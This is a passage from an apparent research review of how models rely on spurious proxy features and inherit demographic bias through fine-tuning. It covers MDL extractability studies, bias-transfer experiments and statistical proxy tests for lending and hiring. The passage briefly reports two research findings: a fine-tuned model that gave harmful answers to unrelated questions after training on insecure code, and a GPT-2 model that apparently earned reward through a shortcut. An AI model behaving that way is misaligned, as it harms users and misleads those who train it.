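The language experiment had no target-only sentences in training or testing because they were hard to generate. This weakness matters a lot for discrimination. A forklift screener that hired only applicants with both a licence and military service would make no mistakes on "both", "neither" or spurious-only applications, so it would pass the 0.99 threshold while still relying on military service. It would also reject every licensed applicant who never served, including most of the women.

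Adding unqualified veterans to the training data penalizes the model for hiring them, but not for rejecting qualified people who aren't veterans. The synthetic task did include target-only test examples, and the network with the easy target still got them right. With the hard targets, the network could learn to handle "both" sequences and still fail on target-only ones.

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, found the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a model produces text and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring text more likely. They gave GPT-2 the openings of film reviews to continue. They rewarded it for positive continuations when the opening contained the target feature, and for negative ones when it didn't. A separate network scored how positive the text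 was.

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Ratio of bits, spurious to target | Spurious-only rate needed for high reward on spurious-only prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The prompt starts with "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| A high rating out of 10 | The word "review" after the rating | 0.57 | 5% |
| An even number of spaces near the start | The prompt starts with a dash | 0.19 | 50% |

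The model needed no counter-evidence on tasks where the target feature was easier to extract than the spurious one. This is the ordering Lovering and colleagues would predict. Cruz and colleagues report similar results for a larger version of GPT-2, although they used the smaller model's MDL values.

The 50% figure is less convincing than the other two. In that task, the reward on prompts with both features fell sharply at high spurious-only rates. Cruz and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 may have learned to write negative text whatever the prompt. That would earn high reward on spurious-only prompts without using the target feature, so the model may never have learned that feature.

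On target-only prompts, more counter-evidence clearly helped in the rating task, but in most of the other tasks it did not lead the model to the right behaviour. A developer who wants to remove reliance on a proxy should probably collect examples of qualified people who lack the proxy as well as unqualified people who have it.

### When easy features crowd out better ones

In the experiments so far, the target feature predicted the label perfectly. Real features seldom do, and a network can then rely on an easier feature even if it is less accurate. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained a five-layer network on 256 examples, each with 32 yes/no inputs. A single linear layer could compute the easy feature from half of the inputs. The hard feature, in the other half, required an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. No linear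 layer can compute an exclusive-or.

The hard feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the easy one did, then tested the network on data in which only one of the two features was informative. The network already preferred the easy feature when it was right only 80% of the time. The easy feature was also the more decodable one before training began, as the extractability hypothesis requires. (With so few examples, Marty and colleagues' compression account would also favour the simpler rule, so more data might reverse the preference.)

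The pattern was similar in images. In untrained image networks, probes read colour most accurately, then shape, then texture. When colour and shape both predicted the label perfectly, the trained network encoded colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to read than before training. The image experiments measured only what the networks encoded, so the experiment with yes/no inputs is better evidence about reliance.

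That experiment also adds to the evidence that networks can encode information they don't use, as the sentence-judging networks did with tense. Probes could still recover individual input values from the final hidden layer with about 80% accuracy when the feature those inputs belonged to was unrelated to the label.

Pretraining on a wide range of tasks might solve the problem, because the network then has to learn the hard features too. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested something close to this by training networks to report an easy feature and a hard one through separate outputs, so that neither could replace the other. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd.

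The networks learned both features perfectly, yet the easy one accounted for far more of the variation in their last hidden layer. Lampinen and colleagues then trained new classifiers on this layer to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When the features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one, even though the networks had learned the other just as well.

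People often simplify a network's representation by keeping only its top principal components, the directions in which it varies most. In one network that Lampinen and colleagues studied, the top two components were enough to recover the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. An auditor who examines only the top components could therefore miss that a model identifies a group through a complicated combination of inputs.

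The preference for easy features has exceptions. In one experiment, ResNets represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour faster. Small networks trained with the popular Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, ended up slightly biased towards the hard feature. Learning speed is therefore an imperfect guide to how strongly a network will represent a feature.

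### Could a developer use this to forecast reliance?

Lovering and colleagues found a correlation across 20 datasets, but it is too imprecise to tell a developer how much counter-evidence a model will need on a new dataset. They didn't fit a rule on some of the datasets and check its predictions on the others. They also tried only seven spurious-only rates, so they knew each model's requirement only roughly. A developer who measured a ratio of 0.5 could guess that a model would need more counter-evidence than at a ratio of 2, but not whether it would need 1% or 20%. The amount also varied by model. T5 needed more than BERT, possibly because of the output layer that Lovering and colleagues attached to it.

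The experiments also don't establish whether extractability causes reliance. Another property, such as a feature's complexity, might make the feature both hard to extract and hard for the model to adopt. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this and propose making a feature more extractable through an extra stage of training, then checking whether the fine-tuned model uses it more.

Real applications also involve more than one target feature and one spurious feature. A résumé contains thousands of overlapping features, and several weak proxies may together identify a group. To calculate an MDL ratio, a developer has to name both the target and the spurious feature in advance and have labelled examples of each. That is feasible for a suspected proxy such as military service but not for a combination nobody has thought of.

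Finally, a low MDL, like any other successful probe, doesn't show that the model will use the feature at all.

### Evidence from larger models

The models in these experiments are small and old by current standards. The closest test in larger models is *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026), which covers eleven language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

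In one experiment, researchers took facts the models had learned before fine-tuning, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned a model to answer "crab" for Paris and other European places without mentioning continents, then tested it on places that weren't in the fine-tuning data, such as Munich. A model can label Munich correctly only by using what it had already learned about Munich's location.

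Before fine-tuning each model, Mehri and Schütze measured how well a simple linear probe could read the original answers from its representation. Across 70 relations, like the one between places and continents, the probe's accuracy correlated with the fine-tuned model's success on new subjects at 0.87 to 0.92 within each model. Relations that a model recalls easily might do better for other reasons, but the correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for recall, how often the subjects appear in pretraining text, and the number of answers and training examples. When a fine-tuned model gave a wrong label, that label also tended to match the probe's guesses better than the answers the pretrained model would have given.

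This is strong evidence that, in models much larger than BERT, the information a simple probe can extract before fine-tuning affects what the model learns from fine-tuning. But each experiment gave the model only one relation to build on and did not set an easy feature against a hard one, so the experiments neither replicate nor contradict Lovering and colleagues' result.

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) also makes predictions before fine-tuning. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal values into more interpretable features, to estimate which features fine-tuning will shift. From this estimate, it predicts how much performance will change in other subject areas. Its score covers whole subject areas, so it does not predict which of two features a model will use to make a decision.

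Larger models still learn shortcuts. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on facts from Wikipedia. They used a different sentence structure for each subject area, so a model could always tell the area from the structure, and no training example counted against this shortcut.

The instruction-tuned models completed 92 to 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar structure, but only 40 to 51% when Shaib and colleagues used a structure from a different area. Accuracy was still 90 to 93% when they replaced key words with their opposites but kept the structure the same. The largest model did no better than the smallest when the structure changed, so scale didn't remove the shortcut. Shaib and colleagues didn't measure extractability, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone could have predicted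 the shortcut.

### Finding the shortcuts a model uses

If forecasts are unreliable, a developer can fine-tune the model and then test it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates much of this work. A language model reads training examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as short code that returns true or false. Statistical tests keep the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits the text to remove a pattern while preserving the meaning, and Ravuru and Srivastava measure how much the classifier's prediction changes.

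They applied this to the sentence-judging task on which BERT had used its word-overlap shortcut. Of ten patterns that correlated with the labels, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same examples. One pattern multiplied the odds of a "contradiction" label by ten, but neither model relied on it. So the correlations in a dataset do not by themselves determine which features a model uses, and pretraining seems to make a difference, as the extractability hypothesis would suggest.

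The same patterns can help reduce reliance. One method for discounting the patterns raised BERT's accuracy from 52% to 65% on a test set where the word-overlap shortcut fails. A different method, applied to toxic-comment classification, raised BERT's accuracy on the group it classified least accurately from 59% to 72%, slightly better than an earlier result that used hand-labelled groups. Six of the ten patterns found in the comments contained words for demographic groups, though the search had no demographic labels.

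No removal method was best on both tasks, and one that erased the patterns from BERT's representation lowered accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs by about 15 percentage points. *UNMASK* finds only patterns that a short piece of code can express. It missed the words for men and women in the comments, and it can't detect writing style, which can reveal gender in a résumé.

### Blocking shortcuts during fine-tuning

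In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) present GRASP, a method meant to stop a model from learning a shortcut without anyone having to identify the shortcut first. GRASP fine-tunes the model twice. The first run trains a small add-on to each of the model's weight matrices. In each add-on, GRASP finds the single direction that accounts for most of the change, which the researchers argue is often the shortcut. It then discards the add-ons and fine-tunes again, removing from every update the part that lies along that direction.

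One test of GRASP used a known failure, in which training a model to write insecure code also makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Ordinary fine-tuning of a 32-billion-parameter model produced such answers 59% of the time, or 4% after excluding incoherent ones. GRASP reduced both figures to zero, and the model still wrote insecure code for 92% of the test prompts, compared with 94% before.

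In a second test, which is closer to the case of a proxy, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on financial advice from Reddit, selecting posts so that 70% leaned politically right. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model's probability of giving a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose from 0.34 to 0.47. With GRASP, it rose only to 0.40, and the financial advice was somewhat better.

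GRASP's guarantee holds only if pretraining did not already link the shortcut to the task, so it probably doesn't cover many proxies for protected traits. Pretraining text already links names, neighbourhoods and occupations to demographic groups. Fine-tuning may therefore need only a small change for the model to start using those links, and that change need not be the largest one fine-tuning makes. GRASP also deliberately leaves in place whatever the model learned in pretraining.

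In *FiLoRA*, Chung, Han and colleagues (2026) instead let the user control how much the model relies on different kinds of evidence, such as the plot of a film and the look of its poster. They train separate add-ons for these kinds of evidence, and a written instruction determines how strongly each add-on counts. They report that instructions to ignore a kind of evidence reduce reliance on it. But someone has to choose the kinds of evidence before training, which is difficult when the proxy is a combination of features that each look legitimate.

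## Experiments on demographic bias carried over into fine-tuned models

Language models pretrained on internet text tend to associate nurses with women and surgeons with men. If an employer fine-tunes one to screen résumés, the screener might keep that association even if nothing in the employer's own data supports it. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, call this idea the bias transfer hypothesis. ("Bias" here means a learned association with a protected trait, or a difference in error rates between groups.)

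If a fine-tuned model's bias carries over from the pretrained model, someone has to correct the pretrained model (upstream mitigation). If most of the bias comes from the fine-tuning data, the employer can correct it downstream by changing that data or how it fine-tunes the model. Researchers have found evidence for both views.

### Planted biases that persist

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, start with a linear classifier. For each training example, gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to

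$$(\sigma(w \cdot x) - y)\,x,$$

where $x$ is the list of features, $y$ is the correct label (0 or 1), and $\sigma(w \cdot x)$ is the predicted probability. If a feature is zero in every new example, its weight never changes. Suppose an old résumé model gives a negative weight to having attended a women's college, and no one in the new data attended one. The retrained model will penalise the next applicant who did just as much as before. (A penalty that shrinks all the weights during training would gradually reduce this one too.)

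Salman and colleagues then tested whether this happens in image networks. They added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the result. They fine-tuned it on several other image datasets without yellow squares. When they added the square to test images, these networks misclassified more of the pictures they had previously got right than networks pretrained on clean photographs did.

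The effect was smaller when Salman and colleagues trained every layer than when they trained only the last one. Several other architectures were less affected than ResNet-18 when every layer was trainable. The researchers also added the square to fine-tuning images at random, so that it predicted nothing. This removed the bias when they trained every layer, but not when they trained only the last.

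Their experiment with faces is more directly relevant to discrimination. They trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on 10,000 celebrity photographs, in which 80% of the old faces were men's and 80% of the young ones were women's. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 other faces, half old and half young. These were all women's faces in one version, 20% men's in another and 50% men's in a third. In all three, the network remained more sensitive to gender than one first trained on balanced data, even when they fine-tuned every layer.

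Biases can also carry over without anyone planting them. Ordinary ImageNet networks associate yellow circles with tennis balls. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned one on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis balls, and found that pasting a tennis ball onto the test images skewed its predictions. Networks trained only on CIFAR-10 were not affected.

### Correcting bias with fine-tuning data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, also found that networks inherit bias, but they reduced it with fairly small changes to the fine-tuning data. They pretrained one network to classify gender and three control networks to recognise hats, fringes or chubby faces. They then fine-tuned all the layers of each network on 1,024 celebrity photographs to recognise one of 11 other attributes, and compared false positive rates for women and men.

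Starting from the gender network produced a larger gap than starting from the most biased control for four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes). Models inherited more bias when the attribute was more correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data and when it was harder to learn than gender. The second finding fits the extractability hypothesis, but both estimates are imprecise because they come from only 22 observations.

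More fine-tuning data also helped. The gender network and the control had similar gaps after about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags.

Wang and Russakovsky then changed the share of women among people with eye bags in the fine-tuning data, while keeping it at 20% in the test data. They either collected different images or gave some existing images more weight. The table shows their results for MoCo, a widely used pretrained network. A negative gap means the network wrongly detected eye bags on men more often than on women.

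| Women's share of people with eye bags in the fine-tuning data | Different images: AUC | Different images: gap in false positive rates | Reweighted images: AUC | Reweighted images: gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | −0.46 | 0.89 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 | 0.89 | −0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

Moving from 20% to 30% cut the gap by about two fifths with almost no loss of accuracy. With only 128 images, larger changes were necessary. The relationship was noisier in more varied photographs of everyday scenes, but raising women's share of the people pictured with chairs from 20% to 40% shrank the gap from −0.024 to −0.002 without changing the AUC.

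Pretraining can also disadvantage a group by leaving it out of the data. Wang and Russakovsky took a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it to recognise household objects, using 128 images, 10% of them from Dollar Street, a collection that includes homes in poorer countries. The network recognised 8.4% of Dollar Street objects, while one pretrained on more geographically diverse photographs recognised 13.1%. When they raised the Dollar Street share to 20%, the ImageNet network reached 21.7%, so the change in fine-tuning data more than made up for the narrower pretraining.

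### Why the image studies reach different conclusions

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because they froze most of the network's layers. Freezing explains the yellow squares result well, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the gender bias in the faces experiment persisted even when every layer was trained.

The networks also differed in what they had learned beforehand. Salman and colleagues' network had already learned to use gender to predict age, and its new task was also to predict age. Wang and Russakovsky's gender network could recognise gender but had never learned to connect it with eye bags or earrings. An association that already helps with the new task is probably harder to remove.

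The studies also measured different things. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned a biased and an unbiased network on the same data, which isolates what the fine-tuned model inherited. The eye-bag table compares models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network on different data. Some of the −0.46 gap must come from the fine-tuning data, in which 80% of the people with eye bags were men. Reducing the gap to −0.05 therefore shows that a developer can shrink the total gap, but not that the inherited part is gone.

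### Reducing bias before fine-tuning

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Jin, Barbieri and colleagues, 2020) is the closest parallel in language models to Salman and colleagues' work. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect hate speech while penalising it for relying on words such as "Muslim". They then discarded the output layer and fine-tuned the rest of the model on a second dataset without the penalty.

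The experiments used template sentences that mention various groups to measure bias. The measure was the sum of the differences between each group's false positive rate and the overall rate. The two sources of text were Gab, a social network, and Stormfront, a white supremacist forum.

| First dataset, then second | Second dataset only | Both, no penalty | Both, penalty on the first | Second only, with penalty |
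|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab, then other Gab posts | 21.5 | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| Stormfront, then Gab | 20.0 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| Gab, then Stormfront | 11.5 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |

Some of the early penalty's benefit remained after the second round of training, but a penalty during the final fine-tuning worked much better. When the two datasets came from different sites, most of the improvement came from the extra training. From Stormfront to Gab, for example, the penalty accounted for less than two of the nearly eight points of improvement.

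The method sometimes failed. Jin and colleagues trained a model to predict occupations from biographies while discouraging it from encoding gender, then fine-tuned it to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Its accuracy gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 9.3 points, smaller than the 10.5 points without mitigation but larger than the 8.0 points for a model that was never trained on the biographies. Freezing the layers to preserve the mitigation lowered bias on Gab but raised it on Stormfront, and reduced accuracy on both.

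### When the new data teach the same stereotype

Steed and colleagues found that reducing bias in a model before fine-tuning had almost no benefit. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict 28 occupations from about 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. For each occupation, they compared how often the model correctly classified people whose biographies had originally used "she" and "he". To measure how strongly the model linked gender to occupation before fine-tuning, they tested which pronoun it rated as more likely in sentences such as "she is a nurse".

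They weakened this association with an algorithm that removes a gender direction from the model's word vectors. The disparities after fine-tuning barely changed. The model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon when the text used "he" instead of "she". Even a version of RoBERTa with no pretraining had nearly the same pattern of disparities across occupations (a correlation of 0.93), though it was less accurate.

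A regression supported the same conclusion. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of women among an occupation's biographies was associated with a 6.5% higher ratio of women's recognition rate to men's. A reduction in the pretrained association as large as the one the algorithm had achieved for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio.

This doesn't rule out bias transfer. The biographies contained the same stereotypes as the pretraining text and were numerous enough to teach them even to an untrained network, so when the stereotypes were removed before fine-tuning, the model learned them again.

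In their second task, Steed and colleagues fine-tuned models to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia, and deleted every comment that mentioned certain identity groups so that the new data lacked the association. The pattern of bias against those groups was almost unchanged in the pretrained model (a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern), but bore no relation to the original without pretraining (0.09). The pretrained model labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, which Steed and colleagues attribute to how people use the word online. As with the women's college, the new data contained little that would change what the model had already learned.

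Together, these experiments suggest that pretrained associations matter most when there is little fine-tuning data or when the data contains no evidence about the feature. With plenty of data, the associations in that data matter more. But the type of model and the method of mitigation may also affect how much bias carries over. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) reports that changing gender bias in the word vectors of an LSTM, an older kind of language model, did affect its bias on a later task.

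### How much gender remains after fine-tuning

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022), in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, used the same collection of biographies to measure how easily gender can be extracted from a model's internal representations. They measured this by minimum description length and reported it as a compression rate, which is higher when gender is easier to extract. Fine-tuning RoBERTa to predict occupations lowered the rate from 10.1 to 4.1, so gender became harder to extract even without any attempt to remove it.

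They then changed the fine-tuning data in three ways. Subsampling dropped biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, oversampling repeated biographies to reach the same balance, and scrubbing deleted first names and words such as "she" and "husband". To measure bias, they correlated the gap between women's and men's recognition rates in each occupation with the occupation's share of women. A correlation near 1 means the model recognises women better in mostly female occupations and men better in mostly male ones.

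| Fine-tuning data | Compression rate for gender | Bias after fine-tuning | Bias after retraining the output layer on the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.5 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.6 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.7 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling appeared to work best, but when Orgad and colleagues retrained only the output layer on the original biographies, most of the bias returned. They call this superficial debiasing, because the model still encoded gender but no longer used it in the same way. An employer could undo a vendor's correction like this by retraining the output layer on its own hiring records.

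Subsampling also reduced the bias from 0.84 to 0.16 with RoBERTa's pretrained layers frozen and only the output layer trained. So training only the last layer does not always preserve an inherited bias, although the results with yellow squares might suggest that it does. The result depends on whether that layer can still learn to ignore the feature.

Extractability explained only about 5% of the variation in the bias measure above straight after models were fine-tuned on occupations, and 30% after the output layer was retrained. On the pronoun task, it explained 82% of the variation in the accuracy gap. An auditor could therefore use extractability as a warning that bias might return, but would still have to measure the bias itself.

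### Does rebalancing the data work?

Steed and colleagues also subsampled the biographies to balance the pronouns within each occupation, but this made little difference. The resulting pattern of disparities had a correlation of 0.94 with the original. This seems to contradict Orgad and colleagues, who found that subsampling more than halved their measure of bias on much the same data.

One possible reason is that Steed and colleagues had already removed the pronouns, whereas Orgad and colleagues left them in when they subsampled. Balancing may work well against an obvious cue like "she" but less well against the many weaker cues that remain. The measures also differ, and a correlation between old and new disparities would be 1 even if every disparity halved. However, Steed and colleagues' plots also show little change in the size of the disparities. No one appears to have tested which difference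 matters.

Scrubbing leaves many of those weaker cues in place. Orgad and colleagues could still predict gender from the scrubbed model's representation with 69% accuracy, compared with 91% without scrubbing. Words such as "children" were associated with women and "software" with men, and wording differed by gender even among nurses.

In *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024), Baksi, Singh and Joshi of Wells Fargo's model risk staff repeated Steed and colleagues' experiments with BERT. Rebalancing again failed, so they searched BERT's word representations for terms close to "he" and "she" and deleted the top 75 from the biographies. This reduced the disparity for every occupation, which suggests that deletion can work if it covers enough proxies. However, the experiment used online biographies, not the bank's loan data.

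### Evidence from newer language models

Later studies of larger models attribute more of the bias in fine-tuned models to pretraining than Steed and colleagues did. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compares models before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. The tuning reduced bias somewhat, but the correlation between bias before and after tuning was above 0.98.

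In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) followed one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, through three stages of training after pretraining. They asked each version for stories about workers in 15 occupations without stating the workers' gender. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times the pretrained model's after the first stage, 2.8 times after the second and 3.1 times after the third. The occupational stereotypes remained, so the later training mainly raised the share of women across occupations.

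The fine-tuning data don't readily explain this shift, since they contained only 7.7% more female than male words and associated most of the 15 occupations with men. The prompts could account for part of the first jump, because the pretrained model continued a first-person description while the later versions followed an instruction.

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2025), which covers credit and employment data, challenges Steed and colleagues most directly. Arzaghi and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. The training lowered the probability of the stereotyped answer, raised that of the other, and penalised any difference between the two probabilities. A further penalty kept the model's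 behaviour on neutral text close to the original.

They then used the models to make predictions on three public datasets: German Credit, a US income dataset and US employment records. Gender disparities fell in most settings, without a significant loss of accuracy. The disparities fell further when they added a downstream method, training the model on copies of the data with gender changed. Upstream mitigation may have worked here because the questions, like the later tasks, concerned money and work, whereas Steed and colleagues removed a general gender direction from word vectors.

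Fine-tuning a pretrained model can also make it fairer. In 72% of the fairness comparisons on tabular data in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), fine-tuned language models did significantly better than models given only a few examples in the prompt. Correcting the training data before fine-tuning improved fairness further. The experiment doesn't separate inherited bias from bias in the fine-tuning data, so it can't settle the dispute over where to intervene.

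### Applying the results to lenders and employers

None of these experiments used a model that makes decisions about real applicants. A credit model trained from scratch on a table of loans has no pretrained associations to inherit, so the findings apply mainly to lenders that fine-tune a language model or retrain from an earlier version.

The biography experiments are the closest match to hiring, but their models predict the occupation a person actually has. A résumé screener often learns from recruiters' past choices instead. If those choices were biased, the screener could learn the bias even if its pretrained model was neutral.

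Most of the language experiments also measure differences in error rates between groups. These differences can arise because the model relies on a proxy or because one group's biographies contain less useful information about their jobs. Salman and colleagues' experiment with yellow squares gives better evidence of reliance because the square was the only change to the image. To find out what an employer's screener inherited from its pretrained model, a researcher would need to fine-tune two versions of that model on the same applications, one of them with the association weakened beforehand, and run paired-application tests on both.

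## Definitions of a proxy and the statistical tests based on them

An auditor checking whether postcode is a proxy for race in a lending model has to decide what counts as a proxy. Postcode might reveal applicants' race without affecting any decision, or it might affect decisions for reasons unrelated to race. Tschantz (2022) compared the definitions in use in *What is Proxy Discrimination?* and did not find one that is clearly correct. The definitions lead to different tests, and the same variable can pass one test and fail another.

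| Definition | A feature is a proxy if | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy capacity | It reveals the protected trait | The feature and the trait for a sample of people |
| Close proxy | Its predictive value comes solely or largely from its correlation with the trait | The same, plus outcomes such as defaults |
| Proxy use | It forms part of a calculation inside the model that is associated with the trait and influences the output | The model's internals and the trait |
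| Causal | The trait affects it, and changing it would change the decision | A diagram of what causes what |
| Logical | It helps guarantee a decision by facts that hold only for one group | The model, plus rules that every real applicant satisfies |

### Features that reveal the trait

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) describes proxy capacity as how well a protected trait can be recreated from a feature. An auditor can measure it without looking at the model. Common measures are correlation and mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

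These measures average over everyone, which can hide individual values that reveal a protected trait. In a standard US income dataset, Weerts and colleagues found mutual information of only 0.271 between sex and family relationship, on a scale where 1 means the two are interchangeable. Yet virtually everyone listed as "husband" was male, and virtually every "wife" was female. The average was low because the other relationship categories reveal much less about sex.

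Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, therefore tests the most revealing part of a feature. The test divides the feature into regions, such as the categories of an occupation column or ten equal-sized income bands, and measures the share of people in each region who belong to the group. The feature is a proxy if the highest share reaches a threshold $T$:

$$\max_R P(Z=1 \mid X \in R) \ge T,$$

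where $X$ is the feature, $R$ is a region and $Z=1$ means that a person belongs to the group. (Sharma works at Upstart, an online lending platform that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.)

A fixed threshold for the probability of membership, such as 95%, would require much stronger evidence for a small group than for a large one. The strength of evidence is the Bayes factor $B$, the number by which a region multiplies the odds of membership. If half of all applicants belong to the group, the odds start at 1, and reaching 95% (odds of 19) takes a Bayes factor of 19. If 3% belong, the odds start at about 0.031, and reaching 95% takes a factor of about 614.

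Sharma fixes the Bayes factor instead and calculates a threshold for each group from its overall share $\pi$, the base rate:

$$T = \frac{B\pi}{1-\pi+B\pi}.$$

| Base rate | Bayes factor needed to reach 95% | Threshold when $B = 19$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 614 | 37% |
| 20% | 76 | 83% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 99% |

With small regions, the test can detect small pockets of group members, but it is also prone to finding high shares by chance, especially because it picks the highest share. Sharma recommends comparing the threshold with the lower end of a confidence interval.

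### How well the capacity test works

Sharma first tried the test on synthetic data with 10,000 records and a base rate of 20%. Three features each had a region where 83% of people belonged to the group, the threshold for $B = 19$. For the first feature, the share rose smoothly with the feature's value. For the second, it jumped in a single tenth of the data near the middle. The third was a yes/no feature true for 1% of people.

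| Feature | Highest share, as estimated | Correlation | AUC | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth rise | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.204 |
| Pocket in the middle | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.098 |
| Rare value | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.009 |

Correlation and AUC barely detected the pocket. The new test measured all three on a similar scale, but its average estimates were slightly below the true 83%, so it would often fail to flag a feature that only just reached the threshold.

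On the income data that Weerts and colleagues used, the test flagged "husband" for men and "wife" for women. It also flagged several countries of birth for Asian and Pacific Islander people, who made up 3% of the dataset. One was Japan, although only 58% of the 92 people born there belonged to the group. Mutual information ranked birth in the United States above all of these countries, because being born there is strong evidence that a person is not in the group.

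A value can be flagged as a proxy without reliably identifying group members. For example, birth in the Dominican Republic counted as a proxy for the racial category "other". Only 20% of the people born there were in that category, but this was far above its base rate of 0.8%.

The result also depends heavily on $B$, which the lender chooses. In Californian census data, 29% of people without a high-school diploma belonged to the category "some other race", compared with about 12% overall. With $B = 3$ the threshold is 28%, so education counts as a proxy. With $B = 19$ the threshold would be about 72%, and education would pass easily. Sharma suggests that lenders could set $B$ from the Bayes factors of features they already consider acceptable, such as credit scores. That would be consistent, but it would also build current practice into the test.

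### Adjusting a feature instead of deleting it

When a feature fails, a lender usually deletes it and loses some accuracy. Sharma proposes a feature adjuster, a small model that calculates a correction from the applicant's other features and adds it to the proxy. Training the adjuster means minimising

$$\text{highest group share after correction} + \lambda_c \times \text{size of the correction},$$

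where a smaller $\lambda_c$ allows larger corrections. Training uses the protected trait, but the lender doesn't need it when scoring new applicants.

On the invented data, one setting lowered the highest group share by 35 to 72%. When the proxy was a strong predictor, the adjusted version kept 68 to 90% of the accuracy that deletion would have lost. In the Californian data, deleting education reduced the AUC for predicting high income from 0.896 to 0.887. One adjuster lowered the highest share from 29% to 16% and avoided about three quarters of that loss. Adding random noise to education lost much more accuracy for the same reduction in the share.

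The method has a serious weakness because the lending model receives both the adjusted feature and the columns the adjuster used to calculate the correction. A flexible enough model could learn to undo the correction and recover the original feature, so the inputs together contain as much information about the trait as before. Sharma acknowledges that the method covers only what a single feature reveals about the trait. A lender who used it would still have to test the finished model.

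### Close proxies and omitted-variable bias

Proxy capacity does not account for why a feature is useful. A genetic test for the sickle-cell allele correlates with race, but as Tschantz points out, it would be odd to call it a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict sickle-cell disease. The close-proxy definition avoids this problem because it depends on whether the feature still predicts the outcome once the trait is known.

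The earlier example with two postcodes shows how the test works. A model that uses only postcode predicts default rates of 18% in A and 12% in B, but the gap disappears once the lender adds the group column.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. When a model leaves out a variable that matters, the variables it keeps absorb part of the effect. For a linear model,

$$\tilde b = b + c\,\delta.$$

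Here $\tilde b$ is the postcode gap without the group column, $b$ is the gap with it, $c$ is the difference in default rates between the groups, and $\delta$ is the difference in group 1's share between the postcodes. In the example, $b = 0$, $c = 10$ percentage points and $\delta = 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, so $\tilde b = 6$ points. All of postcode's predictive value comes from its correlation with group, so postcode is a close proxy.

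But Sharma's capacity test would not flag postcode at $B = 19$. Group 1's share rises from 50% overall to 80% in postcode A, a Bayes factor of only 4, and a factor of 19 would require a share of 95%. The test can therefore miss a feature that is useful only as a stand-in for the group.

Most real cases are less clear. Suppose that living in postcode A also raised the default rate by 4 points within each group, perhaps because a large local employer had closed. The gap without the group column would be 4 + 6 = 10 points, of which 60% comes from group. Someone would still have to judge whether 60% is enough to say that postcode's predictive value comes "largely" from group.

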